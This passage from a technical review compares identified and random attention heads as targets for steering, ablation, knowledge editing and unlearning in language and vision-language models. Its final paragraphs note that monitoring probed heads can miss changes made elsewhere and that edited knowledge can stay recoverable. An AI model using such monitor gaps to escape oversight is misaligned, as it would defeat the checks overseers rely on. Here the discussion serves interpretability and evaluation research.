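A score of 0.2 means the correct option's probability is 20 percentage points higher when the heads attend to its photograph than when they attend to the wrong one. Both probabilities are measured with the same heads, image and question, so subtracting one from the other removes the model's initial preference for that option and any side effects that are the same for both photographs.

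To test necessity, they stopped the heads from attending to any part of an image and measured how far the probability of the correct option fell. They did this once with a matching image, which showed the correct option, and once with a mismatched image, which showed none of the options:

necessity score(S) = mean drop with matching image − mean drop with mismatched image

Each identified set had 20 layer-matched random sets as controls, or 250 in some necessity tests. The random sets' average necessity scores were all within 0.004 of zero.

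| Images | Question about | Attention from | Steering score | Random sets' mean steering score | Steering p | Necessity score | Necessity p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comics | position | last token | −0.003 | −0.039 | 0.43 | −0.009 | 1.00 |
| Comics | position | answer | 0.033 | −0.079 | 0.24 | 0.017 | 0.048 |
| Comics | position | question | 0.139 | 0.061 | 0.33 | 0.043 | 0.048 |
| Comics | object | last token | −0.303 | 0.303 | 1.00 | 0.002 | 0.38 |
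| Comics | object | answer | 0.078 | 0.173 | 0.62 | 0.030 | 0.048 |
| Comics | object | question | 0.173 | −0.086 | 0.14 | 0.116 | 0.004* |
| Photos | position | last token | 0.159 | 0.092 | 0.38 | −0.002 | 0.86 |
| Photos | position | answer | 0.073 | 0.025 | 0.43 | 0.038 | 0.048 |
| Photos | position | question | 0.169 | −0.056 | 0.24 | 0.036 | 0.048 |
| Photos | object | last token | −0.132 | 0.257 | 0.81 | −0.002 | 0.76 |
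| Photos | object | answer | 0.102 | 0.084 | 0.43 | 0.010 | 0.095 |
| Photos | object | question | 0.148 | 0.147 | 0.43 | 0.126 | 0.004* |

### The masking result and general damage

The two highest necessity scores, 0.116 and 0.126, were both for attention from the question's words on questions about objects. Subtracting the drop with a mismatched image is meant to remove the effect of general damage, but the amount subtracted was close to zero. The model could only guess on mismatched images, so the probability of the correct option started at 0.217 and had little room to fall on average.

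Kadir and Sonntag therefore also masked sets of heads built to cause general damage. In the table below, attention sinks are heads that attend mostly to the first token. For the last column, the researchers blocked each set's attention to text instead and measured the harm on a question that needed only text.

| Heads masked | Number | Necessity score | Harm from blocking attention to text |
|---|---|---|---|
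| Identified (photos, object, question) | 100 | 0.125 | 0.645 |
| Attention sinks | 100 | 0.007 | 0.012 |
| Heads that attend most to text | 100 | 0.005 | 0.415 |
| Three whole layers | 96 | −0.001 | 0.232 |
| Random heads | 200 | 0.020 | 0.718 |
| Random heads | 400 | 0.025 | 0.776 |

Most of these sets can do serious damage, but blocking their attention to the image barely affected the answers. The strictest control was the 100 heads that attend most to images, because the mask removes the most attention from them. Their necessity score was −0.002, so attending strongly to images is not enough to make a set of heads necessary.

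However, masking the best sets of heads lowered the probability of the correct option only from 0.995 to about 0.885, so the model still usually answered correctly. These heads mattered more in a harder test with a grid of photographs, where the researchers hid only one photograph at a time from them. The two sets produced 53% and 47% of the largest possible effect, while sets chosen by attention from the last token produced at most 1%.

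That test also shows that a rank p-value indicates little about the size of an effect. One of the last-token sets scored only 0.001 but still beat all 100 of its random sets, because their scores were even closer to zero.

### The steering result

None of the 12 identified sets steered significantly better than its random sets. The set with the highest necessity score had a steering score of 0.148, while its random sets averaged 0.147. The two sets chosen by questions about objects and attention from the last token steered the model the wrong way, although their random sets steered it the right way on average.

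The scores of individual random sets ranged from −0.34 to +0.84, and Kadir and Sonntag could not explain why. The 20 random sets for each identified set came from the same layers, and how much their heads normally attended to images explained only 3% of the variation in their scores. The identified sets attended to images three to six times as much as their random sets but had steering scores in the same range.

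These results are not strong evidence that identified and random heads steer equally well, because the controls varied so much that the experiment could easily miss a moderate advantage for the identified heads. The comics set with a steering score of 0.173 was 0.26 above the average of its random sets, but two of those 20 random sets matched or beat it. Nine of the 12 identified sets scored above their random averages, but many of them share heads, so these are not nine independent results.

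The results also depended on the choice of controls. When Kadir and Sonntag matched random heads to the selected heads by attention to images as well as by layer, four of the six head sets selected using questions about position beat all 20 controls. But with only 20 random sets, none of those results could remain significant after correction for 12 tests.

### Gaze heads

Gandikota and Bau (2026), in *Gaze Heads*, had reported much better steering in the same model with the same kind of attention edit. They showed the model strips of six comic panels, asked about each panel in turn, and scored every head by how much attention it gave the panel they were asking about. They called the top 100 "gaze heads".

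They then asked the model what was happening in the whole strip while forcing its gaze heads to attend to one panel. Another language model judged which panel the answer described. Across 3,000 combinations of strip and target panel, the answer matched the target 83.1% of the time, compared with 14.6% when they steered 100 random heads, 0.9% when they steered all the heads, and 16.7% expected from guessing.

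Gandikota and Bau drew the random heads from layers 20 to 35, excluding the gaze heads. When they drew from heads with below-median gaze scores instead, the success rate of random steering rose to 38.6%. If each figure comes from one draw, the increase could be due to either the different pool or chance. Steering with the gaze heads succeeded far more often than with either set of random heads.

Other evidence in the study makes it unlikely that the Qwen3-VL-8B result came from an unlucky draw of random heads. In tests with 5 to 200 heads, editing random heads succeeded at most 15.3% of the time. The edit also transferred to ordinary photographs, where the model named the target object 76.5% of the time with gaze heads and 25.9% with random heads.

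The advantage was less consistent in other models. In InternVL3.5-8B, steering 25 random heads succeeded 29.7% of the time, compared with 14.0% for 25 gaze heads. With 50 heads, random heads still led, 40.7% to 36.0%. Gaze heads led only when more heads were steered, and did best with 140, succeeding 62.7% of the time compared with 31.0% for random heads. Comparing the two groups at 140 heads overstates the gaze heads' advantage, because random heads did best at a different size.

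Kadir and Sonntag also selected heads with the gaze score, and their code chose the same 100 heads as an independent reimplementation. Yet the heads they selected from comics had a steering score of −0.003. The difference may come partly from how the two studies score a damaged model. Gandikota and Bau count an answer as a failure if it is incoherent or nearly identical to the unsteered one. In Qwen2-VL-7B, steering random heads produced junk almost every time, so the random heads scored 0.0%. Kadir and Sonntag compare the probabilities of four letters, which always add up to one even if the model can no longer write a sentence. A random set that badly disrupts the model could therefore get a high or low steering score in their test but would fail in Gandikota and Bau's.

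Whether to count gibberish as a failure depends on the claim. Researchers who want to control what a model writes should count it. Those testing whether a signal can reach the answer through random heads should report it separately, because a random set may fail by breaking the model. For example, *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) found that steering a random half of a model's heads worked much worse than steering selected heads, but it also made the model's output collapse about 17 times as often.

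### Visual retrieval heads

Kadir and Sonntag's objection to single random sets also applies to *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2026). But that study ablated heads instead of steering them, and the objection is weaker there.

Park and colleagues asked models to draw a box around an object described in words. They ranked heads by how much attention each one sent to the correct object while the model wrote its answer, then zeroed the outputs of the top 20. These are the percentages of boxes that the models placed correctly on a standard benchmark:

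| Model | Intact | 20 random heads removed | 20 retrieval heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86.2 | 86.1 | 7.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 91.3 | 91.1 | 20.4 |
| InternVL3-8B | 93.6 | 92.5 | 8.8 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 90.5 | 88.9 | 32.1 |

In seven more models, removing the retrieval heads lowered accuracy to between 5.0% and 21.4%, while removing random heads lowered it by at most 8.0 percentage points. If retrieval heads and random heads were equally important, the chance that removing the retrieval heads would lower accuracy more in all 11 models would be about 1 in 2,048. Some of the models share a language model, but the chance is still only 1 in 256 when counting just the eight different language models.

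A single random set is also more informative when random sets give similar results, as they did in Kadir and Sonntag's masking experiments. The necessity scores of their 250 random sets had a standard deviation of only 0.007, so almost any one of them would have led to the same conclusion. For steering, the same identified heads could have looked excellent or harmful depending on which random set they were compared with.

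General damage is a more serious concern for the retrieval heads, because Park and colleagues did not match the random heads by layer. With the retrieval heads removed, the models still wrote boxes in the correct format but put them in the wrong place, which is evidence against a complete collapse. Removing the heads also lowered scores on seven other visual benchmarks, by 9 to 41 points. These drops fit Park and colleagues' view that the heads find whatever the question refers to, but they would also fit general damage to vision. Kadir and Sonntag's necessity results give some independent support to heads chosen in a similar way, although the version closest to Park and colleagues' ranking, which uses attention from the answer, scored only 0.030 and 0.010 in the main test.

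Kadir and Sonntag also relied on single random sets in several other experiments. On 11 pointing tasks, 20 gaze-type heads had a steering score of 0.139, while one random set scored 0.102, or 73% of that. The difference was highly significant across test items, but this shows only that the identified heads outscored that particular random set, and another draw could have reversed the result.

### How strong steering erases differences

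Kadir and Sonntag took β = 10,000 from the code for *Gaze Heads*. An invented example shows what a bias of this size does. Head A normally sends 20% of its attention to the target photograph, 5% to the rest of the image and 75% to text. Head B sends 1%, 5% and 94%. The bias multiplies the weight on the target by e^β and the weight on the rest of the image by e^−β, and the head then rescales all its weights to add up to 1:

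| Bias β | Head A's attention to the target | Head B's attention to the target |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 1% |
| 3 | 84% | 18% |
| 10 | 99.98% | 99.6% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 100% |

At β = 3, the edit works mainly through heads that already attend to the target photograph. At β = 10, both heads attend almost entirely to the photograph, so head A's existing attention to it no longer makes a difference. Neither head can then use information from the text, though the two can still differ in what they copy from the photograph.

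In a small pilot, Kadir and Sonntag tried weaker steering on four identified sets, comparing each with five layer-matched random sets. At β = 3, the two sets with the highest necessity scores had steering scores of 0.869 and 0.789, while their random sets scored at most 0.029 and 0.347, respectively. The gaze heads chosen from comics also beat all five of their random sets, scoring 0.308 against an average of −0.134, but those chosen from photographs did not (0.027 against 0.072).

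With stronger steering, the scores of the three successful sets fell and the random sets' scores spread out. At β = 10, the best two sets had already fallen to 0.317 and 0.396, although the gaze heads chosen from photographs had risen to 0.182. One likely reason for the falls is that the heads also help process text, which strong steering prevents. Blocking attention to text in the best set chosen from photographs greatly reduced performance on a text question, as did blocking it in random heads. Strong steering may therefore disrupt both kinds of set enough to hide the identified heads' advantage.

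The pilot's evidence is only suggestive because five random sets cannot give a p-value below 1/6, and the researchers looked at seven strengths. A follow-up could choose the strength on one group of images and test it on another. It would need at least 239 random sets for each of the 12 identified sets so that a result could remain significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

In Gandikota and Bau's experiment, the difference between gaze heads and random heads persisted under strong steering. With a bias of 1, steering succeeded 33.2% of the time for gaze heads and 4.5% for random heads. The rates were 79.8% and 13.8% with a bias of 10, and 83.1% and 14.6% with a bias of 10,000. The effect of strength therefore depends on the task and on how researchers score the answers. A fair comparison should test both identified and random heads over a range of strengths, because a strength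 tuned only for the identified heads may not suit the random ones.

### Edits that use what a head already carries

Random heads are much less effective when an edit can only move or amplify information that a head already carries. Forcing a random head to attend to a panel, by contrast, gives it new information about that panel. In *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026) used activation patching to study how Qwen3-VL-8B finds the letter inside a named shape. They copied 16 heads' outputs from a run on one image into a run on another. In 85.9% of cases, the model then gave the letter at the position it had found in the first image. Copying the outputs of 16 random heads from the same layers did this in at most 0.1% of cases.

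In *Head Pursuit*, Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2025) used an even simpler edit, multiplying a head's output h by a number α, which is the same as adding (α − 1)h to it. With α = −1 the edit reverses the output, and with α = 5 it adds four more copies. If a head's output contains no information about colours, neither edit adds any.

To find heads for a concept such as colour, Basile and colleagues took the vectors that the model uses to score colour words as possible next tokens. They measured how much of the variation in each head's output a combination of those vectors could reproduce, and ranked the heads by this share. For each set of heads identified this way, they drew ten random sets with the same number of heads in each layer and no heads in common with it.

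The table shows results for 32 heads as a multiple of the unedited model's result, so 1 means no change. The toxicity tests used Mistral-7B, and the image-captioning tests used LLaVA-NeXT-7B.

| What the researchers counted | α | Identified heads | Random sets, median | Random sets, middle half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic replies to prompts from the web | −1 | 0.66 | 1.13 | 1.00 to 1.22 |
| Toxic replies to specially written prompts | −1 | 0.49 | 0.95 | 0.91 to 0.98 |
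| Colour words in captions | −1 | 0.14 | 1.21 | 1.08 to 1.34 |
| Colour words in captions | 5 | 2.44 | 0.96 | 0.80 to 1.18 |
| Emotion words in captions | −1 | 0.03 | 1.18 | 1.08 to 1.51 |
| Emotion words in captions | 5 | 4.57 | 1.02 | 0.88 to 1.17 |

Steering the identified heads could make colour words either rarer or more common, which general damage would be unlikely to do. The captions also remained usable. Reversing the 32 colour heads lowered a standard measure of caption quality to 80% of its original value, while reversing random heads lowered it to 98%. Reversing only eight colour heads kept 96% of the quality and still removed almost three-quarters of the colour words.

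Basile and colleagues also made a comparison that works much like a damage-matched control. They chose 32 colour heads with the logit lens, a simpler method that converts a head's output directly into scores for words. Reversing these heads lowered caption quality to 81%, almost exactly as much as reversing the original 32, but left 54% of the colour words, compared with 14% for the original heads. Worse captions alone therefore cannot explain why reversing the original heads removed more colour words.

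Reversing random heads sometimes reduced accuracy, particularly when models had to classify images. With 32 random heads reversed, Gemma3-12B kept a median of only 41% of its original accuracy on traffic signs, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B kept 53% on textures. With the identified heads reversed, they kept 0% and 18%, but some of that loss was probably a general effect of reversing heads.

With ten random sets, the p-value cannot fall below 1/11, or about 0.09. Basile and colleagues also report only medians and interquartile ranges, so a result outside the range could still be less extreme than two of the ten random sets. They did not match the random heads to the identified heads on output norm. Multiplying a larger output by 5 adds a larger vector to the residual stream, so the identified heads may have received larger edits than the random ones.

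## Why can edits at random heads work as well as edits at identified heads?

Edits at random heads can work as well as edits at identified heads when training fits each edit to the heads where it is applied. Later layers respond to a vector regardless of which head wrote it, so training can often find a vector that changes the answer, even at heads that normally play no part in the behaviour. The clearest demonstration comes from research on making language models more truthful.

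### Inference-time intervention

Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, introduced a steering method for models that give false answers despite carrying information about which answer is true. They used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, each with several true and false answers. The method has five steps:

1. Run the model on each question followed by a true or false answer, and record every head's output at the last token.
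2. For each head, train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the head's output whether the answer was true.
3. Rank the heads by their probes' accuracy on held-out answers and select the top K.
4. For each selected head, find the direction from its average output on false answers to its average output on true ones.
5. While the model writes, shift the selected heads' outputs in that direction at every token.

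The edit to a selected head is

r ← r + ασu

Here r is the head's output, u is the direction from step 4, σ is the standard deviation of the head's outputs along u, and α is the strength of the edit.

In LLaMA-7B, many probes did no better than guessing, but the best was 83.3% accurate. In Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, the edit raised the main score from 32.5% to 65.1%. This score multiplies the share of true answers by the share of informative ones, because a model could be perfectly truthful by always replying "I have no comment".

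Li and colleagues also tried random directions, which barely changed LLaMA-7B's score (31.2%, against 30.5% without an edit and 42.3% with the main method). Editing every head raised the score to only 35.4%. Neither comparison tests whether editing the selected heads works better than editing an equal number of other heads.

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, ran that test on Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 heads. They selected the 16 heads with the most accurate probes and drew 16 random sets of 16 heads. They computed a separate mean-difference vector for every random head and tried a range of strengths. The identified heads scored much higher than the random sets (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), many of which had no noticeable effect. With 16 random sets, a rank p-value cannot fall below 1/17, or about 0.06, so the reported p-value must come from a test with stronger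 assumptions.

### Why the random heads received poorer vectors

Wang and Veitch suspected that this comparison was unfair, because they used the same activations to select the heads and to compute the vectors they added. Heads rank highly when their outputs for true and false answers differ clearly, and these are also the heads for which the difference between the two average outputs is easiest to estimate.

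Suppose a head's output has 128 numbers, each with a standard deviation of 1, and a researcher estimates a direction by taking the difference between the head's average outputs on 2,000 true and 2,000 false answers. Sampling noise alone would give that difference a length of about 0.36. If the real averages are 2 apart, a probe can be right 84% of the time, and the estimated direction has a cosine of 0.98 with the real one (1 is a perfect match and 0 is a right angle). If the real averages are only 0.05 apart, the probe is right 51% of the time and the cosine is 0.14, so the vector is mostly noise.

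More data would reduce the noise, but the method would still favour the identified heads. It measures how a head's output normally differs between true and false answers, and a head that carries no information about truth has no such difference. Adding some vector to that head's output might still make true answers more likely through its effect on later layers, but the researcher would have to find that vector by testing how different vectors change the answer.

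### Training the edit

Wang and Veitch searched for such vectors by training them on pairs of answers, using an objective called IPO that other researchers had developed for training models on preferences. For a true answer y⁺ and a false answer y⁻ to the same question, the edit's effect is

m = log[π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)] − log[π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻)]

Here π₀ is the original model's probability of an answer and π is the edited model's. Training minimizes (m − 1/(2τ))², where τ is a setting. With τ = 0.1, the target for m is 5, which means multiplying the odds of the true answer over the false one by about 150. This target discourages training from raising m further and changing the model more than necessary.

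The edit itself changes a layer's output to

x′ = x₀ + (a·o)(W₁b₁ + W₂b₂ + … + W_H b_H)

Here x₀ is the residual stream after the unedited attention block, o is the list of all the layer's head outputs, and W₁ is head 1's block of the output projection. Training adjusts the vectors a and b. The number a·o sets the strength of the edit for each input, and b₁ is the vector added at head 1. The edit is called a rank-one update because the matrix it adds to the output projection is built from only two vectors. Wang and Veitch confined the edit to chosen heads by fixing b at zero for all the others.

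Wang and Veitch used unrestricted training as the benchmark for the best possible result. They describe it as fine-tuning the whole model, although it too made only rank-one changes to the output projections. Training at the 16 identified heads did about as well as this benchmark and far better than the original recipe. But training edits at the same random sets of heads that had done so badly before often worked just as well, so the success at the identified heads is not strong evidence that truthfulness depends on them.

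They then trained edits at 24 random heads, one head at a time. Five of the 24 heads matched the benchmark, and none of those five had high probe accuracy. That is 21% of the sample, with a 95% interval of roughly 7% to 42%, so roughly 70 to 430 of the model's heads might each be enough to match the benchmark alone. If the true share is 21%, a random set of 16 heads has a 98% chance of including at least one such head. This could explain most of the random sets' success.

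Location still mattered to some extent, since 19 of the 24 heads were not sufficient alone. Wang and Veitch don't report how often a single identified head was sufficient. If nearly all identified heads were, they would still be better places to edit than most heads.

The trained edit can also use information from outside the chosen heads. The vector b is limited to those heads, but a can read every head in the layer. An edit at a random head could therefore set its strength using an informative head elsewhere in the layer, and use the random head only to write the result. Keeping the strength constant would rule this out.

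### Constant vectors at random heads

Yin, Ye and Durrett (2024), in *LoFiT*, had already trained constant vectors at both identified and random heads. They used three models and edited 3% of the heads in each. One task was the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA. The others were MQuAKE, which asks for the consequences of an imagined fact, and CLUTRR, which asks how members of a family are related. These are the average percentages correct over the three models:

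| Task | No edit | Untrained vectors, probed heads | Trained vectors, random heads | Trained vectors, probed heads | Trained vectors, LoFiT heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 29.7 | 31.9 | 52.0 | 56.8 | 58.4 |
| MQuAKE | 22.5 | 41.4 | 68.1 | 72.5 | 73.0 |
| CLUTRR | 63.2 | 69.4 | 88.2 | 86.4 | 88.7 |

LoFiT selects heads by learning a scaling factor for each number in every head's output and keeping the heads with the largest factors.

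Training mattered much more than the choice of heads. Trained vectors at random heads beat untrained vectors at probed heads by 19 to 27 percentage points. With trained vectors, using the LoFiT heads instead of random heads added 0.5 to 6.4 points. On CLUTRR, random heads beat probed heads in all three models. Yin and colleagues tried other ways of drawing random heads, including equal numbers from each layer, but these worked worse, so the table shows their strongest random control.

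### How later layers can read the signal

A head in Alpaca-7B produces 128 numbers, so it can write in only 128 of the residual stream's 4,096 dimensions. Suppose that adding a vector in some direction would make true answers more likely through its effect on later layers, and that this direction is unrelated to the head. The closest vector the head can write will typically have a cosine of about √(128/4,096), or 0.18, with that direction, compared with about 0.016 for a random vector. A trained vector at a random head can thus be more than ten times as well aligned as a random vector, which helps explain why Li and colleagues' random directions did almost nothing.

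Sixteen heads can together write in up to 2,048 dimensions, which raises the cosine to about 0.71. The real task is probably easier than this calculation suggests, because more than one direction is likely to help, and training can search for any of them in any layer after the edit. Training can also avoid vectors whose other components do damage.

In Li and colleagues' method, the shifts to the selected heads in a layer add up to one fixed vector, which can be stored as a constant in the output projection. If shifts to another set of heads add up to the same vector, the edited model will behave identically.

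### Tuning both sides equally

A random-head control for steering is fair only if the researcher tunes the edit equally well for the identified and the random heads. That means using the same training objective and data, trying the same number of settings for each set of heads, and comparing each set's best setting on prompts not used for tuning.

The same setting can suit one edit better than another. Wang and Veitch found that edits to fewer heads needed higher learning rates (the size of each training step): 0.0001 for all heads, 0.0005 for 16 heads and 0.002 for a single head. If they had used 0.0001 throughout, edits to single heads might have looked useless. The best steering strength may also differ between edits, as in the experiments that forced visual heads to attend to one photograph.

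The comparison also favours the identified heads if they are tested at more settings than the random heads and only their best score is kept. Keeping the best of 20 equally good settings raises the score by about 1.9 standard deviations of measurement noise on average, compared with testing one setting. For the same reason, masks found by optimisation need equally optimised controls.

A comparison that uses a fixed, untrained steering method is still useful to someone who plans to use that method. Under Li and colleagues' method, the probed heads are the better choice.

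### Finding a fact and editing it

Research on factual knowledge had already found a similar gap between locating a fact in a model and editing it. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) used causal tracing, which estimates where a model carries a fact while it processes a prompt. In one example, a model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 as the location of the Space Needle. Adding noise to the words "Space Needle" reduces this to 0.001. The researcher then restores the original outputs of a few neighbouring MLP blocks and measures how much of the probability returns.

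Hase and colleagues traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model. They then replaced each fact with a false one using ROME, an editing method that makes a rank-one change to one MLP block's output matrix. They repeated this at nine layers. If tracing showed where to edit, each fact should have been easiest to change in the layers where tracing had found it.

At layer 6, where such edits are usually made, the correlation between tracing results and editing success was slightly negative (−0.13). In most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

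A ceiling effect could be part of the reason, because ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. In those tests, the choice of layer explained only 58.5% of the variation on average, which left much more for tracing to explain, yet tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. That maximum came from an artificial task that closely resembled tracing, in which the edit had to make the model answer a noisy prompt correctly.

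They suggest that an edit in one layer can override information that the model has gathered in others: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." This fits the truthfulness results, in which editing heads that carried little information about truth could still change the answer.

### Unlearning

Unlearning methods try to remove particular knowledge from a trained model. Some first look for the weights that store the knowledge and then change only those. *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) compared random selection with three methods of finding these weights. The models had learned facts about invented authors, and the task was to forget a tenth of these facts while keeping the rest. Each method chose 10% of the rows of the MLP output matrices, where each row corresponds to one neuron. In both models tested, changing random rows balanced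 forgetting and retention better than changing the rows chosen by any of the three methods.

The methods might simply have chosen the wrong rows. To remove that possibility, Lee and colleagues decided in advance where the model would store the knowledge:

1. They trained a model on the facts it should keep.
2. They chose 10% of the rows at random and trained only those on the facts it should later forget.
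3. They ran unlearning either on those same rows or on a different random 10%.

Across four unlearning methods, two models and two measures, none of the 16 comparisons between true and random rows showed a significant difference (all p > 0.3). With one common method in Llama-3.1-8B, the balance score was 0.619 for the true rows and 0.625 for the random ones. Each figure averages only five runs, so a small advantage could have gone undetected.

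These scores measure what the edited model outputs, and a model can stop giving an answer without losing the information. *LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) tested this by planting invented people's personal details in known weights and measuring how well each unlearning method targeted those weights, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For email addresses in a one-billion-parameter model, the best ordinary method scored 0.515 and a method given the locations of those weights scored 0.915, yet the ordinary method suppressed the addresses almost as well.

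The difference appeared when Boglioni and colleagues tried to restore the details by training the models to answer questions about other people. The models leaked the fewest email addresses with the method that was given the true weights, but for numerical details the best ordinary method resisted the attack equally well.

This suggests that location matters more for erasing information than for hiding it. But the two methods also used different training objectives, which may explain part of the difference. A cleaner test would train the same objective on the true weights and on an equal number of random ones, as Lee and colleagues did, and then attack both models.

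In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2025) also found that location can affect how well an edit lasts. Edits to the components that look up a fact held up better across question formats and against relearning than edits to components chosen mainly for their effect on the output.

### Heads chosen by causal mediation

Probe accuracy may be a poor way to choose heads for steering, because it measures what a head's output contains rather than how it affects the model's reply. In *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026) chose heads by their effects instead. For example, they ran a model on a request for prose, replaced one head's output with that head's output on a request for verse, and measured how much more likely the verse reply became relative to the prose reply. They did this for every head and steered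 those with the largest effects.

They compared these heads with probed heads and with heads drawn at random from the whole model, without matching by layer. The tasks were making a model refuse, making it more critical of a user's poem, and making it write in verse. A response counted as a success only if another language model gave it top marks for the intended change, relevance and fluency. The table gives average success rates over three models and three tasks:

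| Steering vector | Heads chosen by mediation | Probed heads | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference between averages (untrained) | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.32 |
| Average from the contrasting prompts (untrained) | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| ReFT (trained) | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.24 |

Sankaranarayanan and colleagues found that heads chosen by mediation did best with every kind of steering vector, but their advantage over random heads was smallest with vectors trained using ReFT. At least one of the three versions of their selection method significantly beat a baseline in 94% of comparisons when the vector was a difference between averages, but in only 44% with ReFT.

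This agrees with Wang and Veitch's result that training reduces the value of choosing the right heads, though it does not compare equally well-tuned edits. The trained vectors did worse than the untrained ones, so they were far from optimal. This may be partly because the researchers extracted a vector from the trained edit and rescaled it, instead of applying the edit directly.

Each figure is also an average over 120 combinations of steering strength and number of heads, many of which work poorly. A set of heads can have a higher average because it works over a wider range of settings, even if another set does equally well at its best setting. On the poem task, steering a random 3% of heads could succeed every time. In some models and tasks, steering all the heads worked about as well as steering the selected ones.

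### Which localisation claims survive

Wang and Veitch's results show that the 16 probed heads are neither the only places nor clearly the best places to edit Alpaca-7B to make its written answers more truthful. The results also suggest that truthfulness may not be localised at all, but the evidence for this is weaker because a trained edit can create a mechanism that the original model never used.

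An edit can also change a model's answer while leaving the mechanism behind the old answer in place. *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing (2025)* examined edits that seemed to replace a fact but left the old answer recoverable, and found that certain attention heads in later layers still carried the original knowledge. Finding out which heads the unedited model relies on therefore still requires ablation.

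The claim that the probed heads carry information about truth also still holds, because it is based on the probes' accuracy, not on steering. These heads even kept a slight advantage over random heads after training when Wang and Veitch scored the model on multiple-choice questions, and Yin and colleagues' multiple-choice results for TruthfulQA show a similar pattern. A multiple-choice score compares the probabilities of fixed answers, which the model might almost never write. An edit could therefore change the model's choice without changing what it writes, for example by raising a true answer's probability from one in a million to one in a thousand.

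Even if the heads carry this information, monitoring them is not a reliable way to check a model's truthfulness. Wang and Veitch point out that a change elsewhere in the model can alter its answers and may not be detectable in the monitored heads.
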